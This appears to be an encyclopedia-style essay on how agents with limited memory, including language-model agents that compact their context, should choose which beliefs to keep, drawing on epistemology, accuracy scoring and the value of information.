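# Which propositions should an agent with limited memory keep beliefs about?

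## The problem of limited memory

No person, animal or computer program can store everything, so each holds beliefs about some matters and none about others. A deliberate choice, a habit or a rule built in by a designer determines which. Philosophers treat this selection as a question about rational belief, while economists and computer scientists treat it as a question about scarce resources. It has also become an engineering question, because language models now work on tasks that involve more text than they can process at once.

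For example, an office assistant, whether a person with a small notebook or a program with a small file, might be able to carry only a few notes from one day to the next. It has to choose among three facts: the printer jams unless the paper goes in face down, the side door opens with a code, and payments from one of the company's accounts need a second signature. The printer comes up most days, the door occasionally, and the account rarely.

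An agent can forget a side constraint without any sign that it has done so. A side constraint is an instruction about how to do a task that stays in force beyond the current step, such as the rule about signatures. If the assistant forgets the printer note, the paper jams and somebody notices. If it forgets the code, it can't open the door and knows what it is missing. But if it forgets the rule about signatures, the next payment may well go through as usual, and nothing the assistant can see shows that a rule applied. Safety can therefore depend on the agent's forgetting policy, which determines what is removed from memory or left unused when space runs short.

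### Propositions, credences and bounded agents

A proposition is a claim that is true or false, such as "this account needs a second signature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the received view is that the objects of belief are propositions and that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, roughly the ways things could be that would make the claim true. A proposition is therefore different from the sentence that expresses it, so a summary can reword a note entirely without losing the proposition, but can lose it by changing a single word, such as "needs" to "has" in the example.

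A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent's credences show in what it will bet on, prepare for or check. Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, distinguishes a credence from a belief about a probability, since someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without having an opinion about the probability of rain.

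A bounded agent has too little memory, time or computation to consider everything relevant. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who was criticizing "economic man", the textbook decision maker who considers everything and picks the best option. According to Doyle's *Bounded Rationality* (1997), this ideal requires maximizing expected utility using a complete and consistent ordering of preferences and a probability measure. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing it with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms have, "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist". The environment matters for memory because a note about a printer is worth keeping only in an office that has the printer. Simon's later dictionary entry, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), names two limits, one on knowledge and one on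 computational capacity. The term has since spread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to accounts of both how people decide and how they should.

### Having no attitude

An agent that has never considered whether the account needs a second signature has no credence in that proposition, and no number, including 0.5, represents this state. Credences in a proposition and its denial sum to 1, so an agent with a credence of 0.5 thinks the account is exactly as likely to need a second signature as not. With money at stake, that is a good reason to ask before paying. An agent that has never considered the question lacks this reason because it has no credence to weigh.

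Suspended judgment is a further state, in which the agent has considered a question, accepts neither answer, and keeps the question open. It often goes with a middling credence. Staffel's spectator at a five-horse race, for example, has a credence of 0.5 that Darwin's Pride will win and believes neither that it will nor that it won't. But someone with a credence of 0.6 might also suspend judgment.

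One tradition in formal philosophy describes suspending belief in a proposition as removing it from the agent's body of knowledge. Kyburg (1991), in *Giving up Certainties*, attributes this view to the philosopher Isaac Levi. On this view, an agent can doubt almost anything "with relative impunity", because whatever belongs in the body of knowledge will return on reflection. Kyburg remarks that Levi is not concerned with changes in real time. An agent with limited memory has no guarantee that what it removes will return. If it deletes the note about signatures, it cannot recover the note by reflecting on the printer and the door.

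Unawareness is a deeper condition, in which an agent cannot consider the proposition at all. An assistant that has forgotten the rule could still understand a question about it, but an assistant with no concept of a countersignature could not. Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how credences should respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how they should respond to propositions the agent had never entertained.

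### Why no agent can cover everything

Some beliefs take up almost no extra memory. A person who believes that she has exactly two siblings needs no separate entry for not having three, or four, or 12,546. Staffel uses this example to explain a distinction from *Change in View* (1986), a book by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. An explicit belief has its own representation in the mind, while an implicit one is, for example, easy to infer from explicit beliefs. Inference lets an agent have beliefs about many propositions while storing few. But Harman (2011) points out in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that any set of beliefs has infinitely many logical consequences. Drawing them takes time and space, and many useful propositions, such as the door code, don't follow from anything else the agent believes.

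The larger obstacle is the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no propositions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of truth and falsity if they are logically independent, meaning that the truth or falsity of some never settles the others. Thirty have 2^30 = 1,073,741,824. An agent with a complete set of credences has a probability for every combination, and since the probabilities sum to 1, *n* propositions take 2^*n* − 1 separate numbers.

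An agent's credences in single propositions do not generally determine the probabilities of their combinations. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, gives an example. If P has probability 0.7 and Q has 0.6, the probability of both together can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The agent could multiply the two probabilities only if P and Q were statistically independent, meaning that neither had any bearing on the probability of the other. The agent needs so much memory because propositions may bear on one another in so many ways. Pollock calculates that 300 propositions, too few to describe many real problems, would require about 10^90 numbers, which is more than the estimated 10^80 to 10^85 elementary particles in the universe.

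The work of checking beliefs for consistency grows in the same way. An agent testing thirty propositions by brute force would go through over a billion cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a complete check of a person's beliefs as impossible, and notes that some epistemologists have therefore given up complete consistency as a standard for rational belief.

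Harman argued that people don't reason by updating credences on everything they learn, because they would need too many credences. Under the standard rule for updating, conditionalization, an agent that learns some evidence E should set its new credence in P to its old credence in P-and-E divided by its old credence in E. The agent must therefore already have a credence in P-and-E. Since it does not know which evidence will arrive, it needs credences for P joined with each possible pattern of evidence. With ten possible pieces of evidence, Harman counted over a thousand conjunctions for every proposition the agent wants to keep up to date. According to Feldman's (1989) review of Harman's book, he concluded that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing. The book also includes a separate principle that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities.

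The count is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, objects that the conclusion assumes the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other. But beliefs about the corner grocery bear on beliefs about East Asian politics only through one other belief, that the newspaper sold there is genuine. A Bayesian network saves memory when few propositions are directly connected. It is a diagram with a node for each proposition and arrows to each node from the propositions that directly influence it. For each node, the agent stores only a small table of probabilities given those direct influences. Thirty propositions with at most two direct influences each need at most 120 numbers, whereas the full list needs over a billion.

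Staffel objects that nobody has to store the conjunctions in advance. A bettor who gives four horses credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 and then learns that the favorite is out can rescale on the spot to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In a less tidy case, a viewer of a Formula 1 race is 0.8 confident that a driver will finish second, hears that he is short of fuel, and drops to 0.05, using only general knowledge of how races go. Staffel grants that this fails when the reasoner lacks the relevant knowledge. That exception is important for an agent choosing what to store, because she can use general knowledge of offices to form a fair credence, when she needs it, that some company accounts need two signatures, but not to work out that a particular account does.

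Bayesian networks can also become too large. Pollock describes a table with 300 numbered blocks and a button for each. Pushing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns a hundred dollars. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. Looking at the table costs a dollar. Most people quickly find the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. Most of the planning programs Pollock surveyed could not encode the problem, because a full description needs a separate probability for each block in each possible set of blocks still on the table. A Bayesian network would have to list all of these probabilities.

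Pollock's remedy is to assume that things are statistically independent until there is reason to think otherwise. This saves an enormous amount of memory, but the agent then treats anything it has no information about as irrelevant. An assistant without the signature note would therefore treat the account as an ordinary one. Kyburg mentions a single rule that takes even less memory. It gives every combination the same probability, though it breaks down in a language with infinitely many sentences. Such a rule would put the need for a second signature at 0.5, along with everything else, and that number would not be based on any information.

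Harman and his critics disagree about whether a limited mind can reason with credences, but on either view the agent keeps only a small part of what it could believe and infers, estimates or assumes the rest.

### Three ways to lose a proposition

The assistant may fail to apply the rule about signatures to a payment for several reasons. It may never have recorded the rule, because it was writing down the door code when the office manager mentioned it. It may have recorded the rule and later deleted it to make room. Or the rule may still be in the notebook, on a page that the assistant does not open before paying. Harman's book distinguishes two of the limits involved, in a passage that Millgram quotes: "a limit to what one can remember, a limit to what one can retrieve".

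All three failures produce the same payment with one signature, so an observer who sees only the payment cannot tell them apart, but their remedies differ. A bigger notebook makes deletion less necessary but does not help retrieval, which may get worse as pages are added. An archive, a full record kept outside working memory, can reverse a deletion if something prompts the assistant to look there. It helps with a rule that the assistant never wrote down only if the archive captures everything as it happens.

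Harman groups forgetting with illness and injury as processes that change what people believe without being reasoning. This fits most human forgetting, which people do not choose. It fits software less well, because somebody writes a program's forgetting policy or trains a model to carry one out, and others can criticize that policy as they would any other decision.

### How a language-model agent remembers

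A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as writing text or calling software tools, and receives the results. Some of its knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this parametric memory in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field. The weights hold a lot of general knowledge, but developers cannot update them quickly, so a rule the office manager states this morning will not be in them this afternoon.

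A model working on a task depends on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the output of tools. When it fills up, many agents use compaction, in which the program replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Agents may also have an external store, such as a set of files or a database, and a retrieval step that copies selected items from the store back into the window. Hu and colleagues use the term "token-level memory" for memory in the form of text, and distinguish it from latent memory, which consists of the model's internal numerical states.

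Their survey divides agent memory into three operations, and a proposition can be lost at each. Formation selects what may be useful later from raw experience and turns it into candidate memories, so the agent never records the rest. Evolution then merges entries, resolves conflicts and may delete items of low utility. Retrieval builds a query from the current situation and returns what matches. A query about a supplier's invoice may return earlier invoices but miss a rule about the account that pays them.

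In the survey's notation, the agent's action is *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *o* is what the agent observes, *m* is what it has retrieved from memory, *Q* is the task specification and π is the agent's way of choosing. A stored proposition can therefore affect the action only if it appears in *m*, *o* or *Q*. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, so they do not retrieve a rule when it becomes relevant two hundred steps later.

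Hu and colleagues treat *Q*, which includes the user's instructions and any external constraints, as fixed within a task unless otherwise specified. In a running agent, *Q* is often ordinary text in the context window, so compaction can remove parts of it. Suppose a user opens a session by stating the signature rule and then has the agent work through fifty invoices. A summary that says the user wants the invoices paid, that forty are done and that ten remain is accurate and useful, but it omits the rule, and the model that continues from it gets no indication that a rule is missing. A protected store, a part of memory that compaction and forgetting policies are not allowed to alter, would prevent this particular loss if the rule had been saved there.

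### What each kind of evidence can settle

Whether the assistant should have kept the rule is a question for argument and mathematics. A theorem can show which memory policy is best for an agent, given the resources that remembering takes, the stakes, and the chance of needing each item, but it can't show that those resource and stake values are the right ones. Harman similarly argues that logic and probability theory, as formal theories, neither describe how people reason nor prescribe how they should, and that any advice drawn from them needs a further premise.

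Experiments can show what people and programs keep in memory. With language-model agents, they can also measure retention (whether an item is still present after compaction) separately from compliance (whether the agent later follows the instruction). An agent may retain the rule requiring a second signature and ignore it, or lose the rule and happen to ask for a second signature anyway. These experiments don't show that the retained items were the ones worth keeping.

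Evidence about the effects of forgetting outside the laboratory comes from records of agents in real use, which show which payment went out, what the error cost and who found it. These records overrepresent errors that somebody noticed. A jammed printer gets reported the same morning, while a missing signature may not be discovered until an audit, if ever.

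## Philosophical arguments over useless beliefs

An assistant that crosses out the rule about signatures to make room for a new door code has made a practical mistake. It is less clear whether it has also reasoned badly, since people drop beliefs all the time without being called irrational. Some philosophers ask whether a rational agent must avoid beliefs it has no use for. Others set usefulness aside and ask whether an agent that wants only accurate credences, ones close to the truth, does better with many or few.

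### From advice about clutter to a ban on junk

Harman advised that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" as part of an argument against logical closure, the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from what they already believe. Somebody who believes that the printer jams can deduce that either the printer jams or the moon is cheese, but Harman thought that a sensible person doesn't use memory and attention on such conclusions. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains that he counted as trivial whatever is useless or irrelevant to anything the person cares about, so a remote and surprising consequence can be just as trivial as a silly one.

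In 2018 the philosopher Jane Friedman turned this advice into a strict requirement. On her definition, a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain in Miami, is junk for a person at a given time if having a belief about it would serve none of the interests she has at that time. A proposition is junk if the question whether it is true is junk. Friedman's principle is that an agent must not believe a proposition while it is junk for her. A proposition and its denial answer the same question, so they are always junk together, and the agent can comply only by having no belief either way.

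Friedman concludes from this that "evidence alone doesn't demand belief". Suppose the assistant counts 212 ceiling tiles while it waits for the printer. It has excellent evidence for the number and no interest in it. A rule of the form "if the evidence for *p* is strong enough, believe *p*" will require the assistant to believe some junk propositions like this one, however strong the evidence has to be, and Friedman's principle forbids it to believe them. She describes two ways to resolve the conflict, and her conclusion holds on both. One can conclude that the evidential rule was never a genuine norm, or keep it as a norm that interests regularly override. A weaker rule, on which strong evidence merely permits belief, runs into the same conflict. Only rules that depend on the agent's interests as well as its evidence avoid it.

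The reasoning is sound if the principle holds without exception, so the dispute is about the principle. Its wording causes trouble for an agent that acts for somebody else, because it counts only the believer's own interests. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues remark in a note that this leaves no room for moral reasons to believe something, unless people have such reasons only where they have an interest themselves. The rule about signatures, for example, protects the company's money, but it is junk for the assistant if the assistant's only interest is to clear the invoices by five o'clock. A defender of the principle could sensibly add the company's interests to the assistant's, but somebody would then have to list them, and the assistant would treat the safeguards for any unlisted interest as junk.

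### The neighbor's umbrella

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues argue that no norm of this kind governs belief. In their main example, you have good evidence that it will rain and that, if it rains, your neighbor will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in your neighbor's umbrella, but then another neighbor pesters you about it, or the question occurs to you while you walk the dog. The answer is obvious, yet under Friedman's principle you must not accept it, even silently. This is hard to believe, because even if you wasted a moment by thinking about umbrellas, you can hardly be at fault for then getting the answer right.

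A defender could reply that anyone who considers a question thereby has an interest in it. The critics don't dispute this use of "interest", but it means that no belief somebody stops to consider is junk, including the one about the umbrella, whether or not the belief helps her get anything she wants. The principle would then never conflict with the evidence on a question that anyone was considering, and Friedman could no longer draw her conclusion about evidence. This dilemma is a stronger objection than the umbrella case because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a story.

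A more flexible version of the principle requires only that an agent not both find *p* to be junk and come to believe it. You could comply by making yourself take an interest in your neighbor's umbrella. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues object that a thinker shouldn't have to change what she cares about in order to follow her evidence.

A case that Friedman published in 2020 looks more favorable to her side. You have to count the windows on the Chrysler Building in limited time. Meanwhile, you could form many well-supported beliefs about the people streaming in and out of nearby Grand Central Station, or work out roughly how many miles you have jogged this year. Friedman concludes that you ought not to, because you would lose count. Her critics reply that the count is urgent and takes all your attention, while the belief about the umbrella need not interrupt anything. They also doubt that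 the mistake lies in believing. Before you judge that more people are leaving the station than entering it, you have asked yourself the question, looked over at the entrance and watched the crowd. Those steps distract you from the windows, and forming the belief adds hardly any further distraction.

They therefore propose that an agent ought not to ask or consider a question that is junk for it. Once the question has come up, the evidence settles the answer, regardless of the agent's interests. They intend this "ought" to be weaker than Friedman's "must". They compare the agent to an employee whose job is to inquire, who would get a bad performance review for asking junk questions but perhaps would not lose the job.

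Another of their examples is closer to the situation of an agent that has to manage its memory. Somebody has hidden directions to a large sum of money in a book of bird trivia, and you have to read the text carefully to find them. As you read, you form useless beliefs about birds. Under Friedman's principle, you were wrong to form each one. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think you do nothing wrong by keeping them, and would go wrong only if you stopped to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

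If Harman's principle is a norm about which questions to ask, though, it doesn't contradict closure, which is a view about what to believe. His critics grant that someone who does ask what follows from her beliefs ought to answer as logic requires. In the undergraduate thesis *An Informationally Novel Sense of Triviality for Harman’s Clutter Principle*, Rasmussen (2026) argues that Harman's argument loses its strength when the principle is read this way, and proposes that whether a consequence is trivial depends on how much novel information it provides.

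Novelty is a safer test for deletion than usefulness. An agent that discards only what it could work out again from its remaining beliefs loses some time, provided it thinks to do so. It would keep the rule about signatures, because nothing else in the notebook implies it. But it would also keep the number of ceiling tiles, so it may never free enough room.

### Deleting an old belief

Friedman's principle and the umbrella case are mainly about acquiring beliefs, whereas a forgetting policy deals with beliefs the agent already has. Whether the principle requires an agent to discard beliefs depends on whether it is a state norm, which concerns the condition an agent is in, or a process norm, which concerns what the agent does. As a state norm, it forbids having junk beliefs, so the agent has to discard a belief as soon as it becomes junk. As a process norm, it forbids only forming them.

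Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reject the state norm with an example about a stove. You learn that one burner runs a little hot, which helps you cook well and safely. A few years later you live in a new home with a new stove, but you still remember the old burner. According to the state norm, something is now wrong with your mind, although only your kitchen has changed. Most people would be more likely to praise your memory than to criticize it. According to the process norm, you did nothing wrong, since the belief was useful when you formed it. You don't violate the norm about questions either, as long as you don't keep wondering about the burner.

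Now suppose the new tenant phones to ask why a pan caught fire. Your interests have changed again, and your old belief is useful again. If you had complied with the state norm, you would no longer have the belief, and you could not recover it because your evidence was the stove you left behind. Friedman's definition counts only an agent's current interests. These could include an interest in being ready for the future, but then hardly anything would be junk, because almost any fact might be useful one day. To separate the belief about the burner from beliefs about the ceiling tiles, the agent would have to replace the test for junk with a calculation of practical value, estimating how likely each belief is to matter and how much the agent would lose without it.

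Suppose the company stops using the account with the signature rule for three months. An assistant that follows the state norm deletes the rule when the account goes idle, and might then pay with one signature when the account reopens. An assistant that follows the process norm keeps the rule if it already had it, but must not record it if the manager first mentions it during the idle months. The norm about questions is more lenient about rarely used rules. The manager's remark has already raised the question, so the assistant may record the answer and keep it, but it should not search for rules about idle accounts.

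However, none of these norms requires the assistant to keep the rule. An agent can violate a norm against clutter only by believing or asking too much. An assistant that deletes the signature rule while the account is in daily use reduces clutter, so criticizing the deletion requires a different norm, such as the evidential kind that Friedman rejects or one about practical consequences.

The leniency toward useless beliefs also depends on facts about people. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues suggest that human storage space may not be scarce enough for trivial beliefs to be much of a burden, and that slower or less accurate thinking may be the more pressing problem. An agent with a full context window has no spare space. If it reads the book of bird trivia, every fact about geese that it keeps displaces something else, whereas the person counting windows needs almost nothing more to keep the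 belief once the counting is done. A designer builds something close to the state norm when she has a program clear out whatever is irrelevant to the current task, even though the norm may be absurd as a criticism of someone who remembers an old stove.

### Does accuracy favor more credences or fewer?

Another question is which beliefs an agent would keep if it cared only about the truth. Accuracy-first epistemologists try to derive the rules of rational credence from that aim. Many of them accept veritism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines as the view that only accuracy has final epistemic value. Others think it also matters how informative or interesting a proposition is.

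The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. Truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, so a credence of 0.8 in a true proposition gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. Philosophers normally use such scores to compare agents that have credences in the same propositions. In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr (2015) argues that philosophers should also compare agents that have credences in different propositions. She reasons that dropping a credence is a way of changing it, and that changing a credence is irrational when the evidence stays the same. To explain why the agent was better off before dropping the credence, a theory of accuracy has to compare the larger set of credences with the smaller one. Carr is mainly interested in agents that become aware or unaware of propositions, but her arithmetic also works for an agent that merely drops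 a credence.

In her example, an agent has a credence of 0.8 in a true proposition, A, and 0.2 in its denial. The agent can add a credence of 0.6 in another true proposition, B, and 0.4 in its denial. The new credences favor B over its denial but are less accurate than the old ones. With squared penalties, whether adding them improves the agent's overall score depends entirely on how one combines the individual scores.

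| How to combine the scores | A and its denial only | With B and its denial added | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.40 | Without B |
| Average penalty (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.10 | Without B |
| Total of positive scores, each 1 minus the penalty (higher is better) | 1.92 | 3.60 | With B |

If the total penalty measures how badly an agent is doing, every credence short of certainty adds to it, and having no attitude is as good as being certain of a truth. On this measure, a rational agent does best by being certain of tautologies, such as "the printer jams or it doesn't", rejecting contradictions, and having no other credences.

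Carr shows that averaging also leaves the agent with credences only in tautologies and contradictions, even though a new credence can raise the average as well as lower it. By the agent's own estimate, a credence of *c* has an expected penalty of *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.16 for A and 0.24 for B. The agent therefore expects an average penalty of 0.20 if it keeps both pairs of credences and 0.16 if it drops B, so it drops B. Dropping A improves its average further, so it drops A too.

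Adding up positive scores reverses the result. Any new credence raises the total unless it is as wrong as possible, so having no attitude is as bad as being certain of a falsehood. An agent could raise its total from 1.92 to 2.92 by becoming certain of both B and its denial, since one of the two must be true. Carr doesn't think this is fatal, because the agent would score even higher with consistent credences in B and its denial.

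Carr also doesn't think this makes everyone with gaps in their credences irrational. Mary, in Frank Jackson's well-known thought experiment, has never seen red and can't conceive of what it is like. Credences about the experience are not among her options, and Carr argues that nobody is irrational for failing to do what is not an option. A harder case is an agent who can invent new concepts at will. She might call her friend Rachel "Srachel" on Tuesdays and wonder whether Rachel and Srachel are two people. If every extra credence is a gain, she seems obliged to keep inventing such concepts. Carr doubts that the new name marks a new possibility, and adds that the only obvious objection would be clutter, which is no problem for an ideally rational agent.

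Carr proposes scoring a missing credence as if the agent were as unopinionated as possible. For a single yes-or-no proposition, this means treating the credence as 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 for the proposition and 0.25 for its denial. The agent with credences only in A then has a total penalty of 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58. Adding a credence of 0.6 in B, which is true, lowers the total to 0.40. If B were false, the same credence would raise it to 0.80. Whether additional credences improve or worsen the score depends on whether they do better than chance.

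The proposal gives no general reward for forgetting. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in B expects to lose a little accuracy by dropping it, and an agent with a credence of 0.9 expects to lose more. The agent expects to lose nothing only if the credence is already as unopinionated as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* has a similar middle point for all-or-nothing beliefs. It scores a true belief as *R* and a false one as −*W*, so two truths and a falsehood total 2*R* − *W*, and propositions without beliefs add nothing. If *W* is three times *R*, a belief is worth having only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be true.

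The proposal's weak point is the phrase "as unopinionated as possible". Scoring every missing credence as 0.5 won't work, because Mary lacks credences about many rival theories of what red is like, and she could not consistently give each of them 0.5. Spreading credence evenly over the possibilities gives results that depend on how they are divided. The claim that the account never needs a second signature gets one half if the only other possibility is that it does need one, but one third if the others are that it always needs one and that it needs one only for large payments. Carr accepts that the choice may be somewhat arbitrary, and offers the proposal as one worth exploring.

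### Phoebe, Daphne and boring truths

Pettigrew examines the same problem with two imaginary people. Phoebe has very accurate credences in a million propositions. Daphne has credences in those propositions and in 999 million others, but each of her credences is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. Suppose the value of a credence is 0.25 minus its penalty, so that a credence of 0.5 is worth nothing. If all the propositions are true and Phoebe has a credence of 0.99 in each of hers, her total is 249,900. If Daphne has a credence of 0.51 in each of hers, her total is 9.9 million, about forty times as much.

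The problem is a version of what the moral philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If every life barely worth living adds something to the value of a world, a large enough population of such lives is better than a smaller population of very happy people. According to *Repugnant Accuracy* (Talbot, 2019), Pettigrew accepts the equivalent conclusion about credences because he thinks every way of avoiding it has consequences that are just as implausible. He also holds that we should judge whether an agent is rational by comparing its credences only with other credences in the same propositions. Daphne can then be better off than Phoebe without Phoebe being irrational, but Phoebe cannot use this test of rationality to decide which propositions to have credences in.

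Talbot thinks accepting the conclusion is a mistake. He compares someone who is almost certain of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with someone who has only a very faint idea of whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary places and times. He argues that if the second person's beliefs have the higher sum of accuracy, then the sum doesn't measure anything good, and an agent has no reason to follow rules that increase it.

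He considers several other solutions. One is to count a credence as valuable only if it is very accurate, say above 0.9 in a truth. But then each credence of 0.89 in a truth makes an agent worse off, and enough of them do more harm than being certain of a falsehood. Another is to let each credence count for less as the total number grows. But then adding good credences can reduce the value of the old ones so much that the agent is worse off overall.

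Talbot concludes that the epistemic value of an accurate credence must depend on its topic. Accurate credences about boring topics, such as the number of dust motes on a desk or the phone number that a stranger's grandparents had in 1972, have either no epistemic value or an infinitesimal amount. No number of them adds up to the value of one accurate credence about something interesting. This solution would not work for Parfit's problem, because it would mean treating some people's lives as nearly worthless however well they went.

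The solution is plausible, but it undermines the accuracy program's best-known result. Supporters of the program argue that credences should be coherent, that is, obey the laws of probability, because for any incoherent set there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. In Talbot's example, proposition B is "A or something else". B can't be less probable than A, so an agent with credence 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B is incoherent. A coherent agent with 0.55 in both has a lower total penalty in every case: 0.405 against 0.45 if both propositions are true, 0.505 against 0.85 if only B is, and 0.605 against 0.65 if neither is.

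Now suppose that A is true and interesting and B is boring. Then only the credence in A counts, or nearly so, and the penalty for it is 0.09 for the incoherent agent and 0.2025 for the coherent one. The coherent agent therefore no longer does better in every case. Talbot proves that for some pairs of propositions no coherent set of credences beats an incoherent one in every case, and he expects such pairs to be fairly common. Arguments for other rules, including some for conditionalization, assume coherence and so have the same problem.

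One repair is to let the agent consider how likely B is to be interesting, but this requires rational credences about what is interesting. Many of those credences concern boring propositions too, so the argument for coherence fails for them as it did for B. Another repair is to treat every topic as interesting, in case one misjudges which topics are. Talbot replies that this policy is not best for everyone. He imagines an agent that mistakes 99 percent of interesting propositions for boring ones, in a setting where only one proposition in 10,000 is interesting. When this agent judges a proposition to be boring, it is still almost certainly right, so it may do better by trusting its judgment.

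Talbot's example concerns coherence, not memory, but it also shows a danger for an agent choosing what to delete. Out of a million propositions, a hundred are interesting, and the agent marks 99 of those hundred as boring. If it deletes everything it marks as boring, nearly all of its deletions are correct, but it loses nearly everything that mattered. The share of correct deletions is therefore a poor measure of a forgetting policy.

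### Accuracy with a full notebook

Carr confines her discussion to ideal rationality, where clutter and limited resources don't matter. Suppose instead that the assistant's notebook has room for only two entries. The assistant is 0.99 confident of the note about the printer, 0.95 confident of the door code, and 0.8 confident of the rule about signatures, which the manager mentioned on the way out of the room. The expected penalties are 0.0099, 0.0475 and 0.16, so an assistant that cares only about accurate credences drops the rule.

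The scoring rules that disagreed about Carr's example all favor the same set here. When every possible set has two entries, the set with the lowest total penalty also has the lowest average and the highest positive total. On Carr's proposal, the same 0.25 is added whichever entry is missing. So when an agent has to fill a fixed space, whether accuracy favors more credences or fewer doesn't affect this choice. But the agent keeps whatever it is surest of and drops half-heard rules and suspicions, which are often what it most needs to check.

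One could try to correct this by giving more weight to topics that matter more, in the spirit of Talbot's distinction. Suppose the rule about signatures counts ten times as much as either of the other notes. An assistant that minimizes its total penalty then has even more reason to drop the rule, because the rule's expected penalty rises from 0.16 to 1.6. Carr's proposal also penalizes leaving the rule out, now by ten times 0.25, or 2.5. Keeping the rule therefore reduces the total penalty by 0.9, while keeping the door code reduces it by only about 0.2, so the assistant keeps the rule. Any weight above 2.25 would be enough for it to keep the rule over the door code.

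How to score a missing credence is therefore a practical question for a limited agent, even though Carr raised it about ideal agents. An agent that assigns no penalty to a missing credence will drop an uncertain proposition more readily the more important it is. The agent also needs a way to set the weights, but Talbot leaves open what makes a topic interesting and whether practical concerns play a part. If they do, the assistant again faces Friedman's problem of deciding whose interests count, and when.

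Carr's view that it can be irrational to drop a credence also holds when memory is limited, though in a weaker form. When its notebook is full, the assistant can't keep every credence, and it is not irrational for lacking one it has no room for, just as Mary is not irrational for lacking credences about red. Carr allows that dropping a credence may be permissible when the options are constrained. The assistant can still go wrong by keeping one set of credences when a better set would have fit.

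She also distinguishes two principles about evidence. Under the stronger one, an agent should change its credences only when it gets new evidence. The weaker one also allows changes when the agent loses evidence, for example by forgetting. Under the weaker principle, an assistant makes a mistake if it deletes the rule about signatures but keeps the manager's email about it, because it still has the evidence that supported the rule. If it also deletes the email, it complies with the principle, because its evidence has changed along with its credence.

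## Calculating what a belief is worth

In the notebook example, the assistant kept the rule about signatures only because somebody had given it more weight than the other notes. Decision theory offers a way to calculate such weights, by comparing how well the assistant would act with and without a note in its memory.

### Information that could change an action

Suppose the assistant has an invoice to pay and a credence of 0.3 that the account needs a second signature. Fetching a signature means a loss of 2 units in time and trouble, and paying without a required signature loses the company 10 units on average. The table shows each loss multiplied by the probability that it will occur.

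| | Pay at once | Fetch a signature | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account needs a second signature (0.3) | −3.0 | −0.6 | Fetch |
| The account does not need one (0.7) | 0 | −1.4 | Pay |
| Total | −3.0 | −2.0 | Fetch |

Without further information, the assistant does best to fetch a signature, at a cost of 2 units. If it could learn for free whether the account needed one, it would fetch a signature only when necessary, and its expected cost would fall to 0.6, so the information is worth 1.4 units. But a belief has practical value only if it could change what the agent does. If the second signatory sits at the next desk and signing costs nothing, the assistant will get a signature every time, and the same information is worth nothing.

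Ronald Howard developed this idea in the 1960s as information value theory, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes as the study of the economic advantage of reducing uncertainty. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof of the central result, which Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that can get free information before choosing expects to do at least as well as it would by choosing at once, and better if the information might affect its choice.

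In the proof, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the table's entry for finding *k* and act *j*. An informed agent picks the best act in each row and adds up the results, which gives Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*). An uninformed agent has to pick one act for all the rows, so it adds up each column and picks the act with the largest total, which gives maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*). The informed agent can't do worse, because it could pick the uninformed agent's act in every row. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published.

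The theorem holds only if looking does not change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update its credences correctly and then choose the best act.

The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed one holds $1,000,000 only if a psychological test predicted that you would take the closed box alone. You may look inside the closed box before choosing. If you followed evidential decision theory, you would refuse to look, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

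Where the theorem holds, an agent never expects to do better by deleting a belief that costs nothing to keep, so any case for forgetting has to rest on the cost of keeping beliefs. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes similar Bayesian lore that apparent exceptions to the value of free information always involve a hidden cost of learning.

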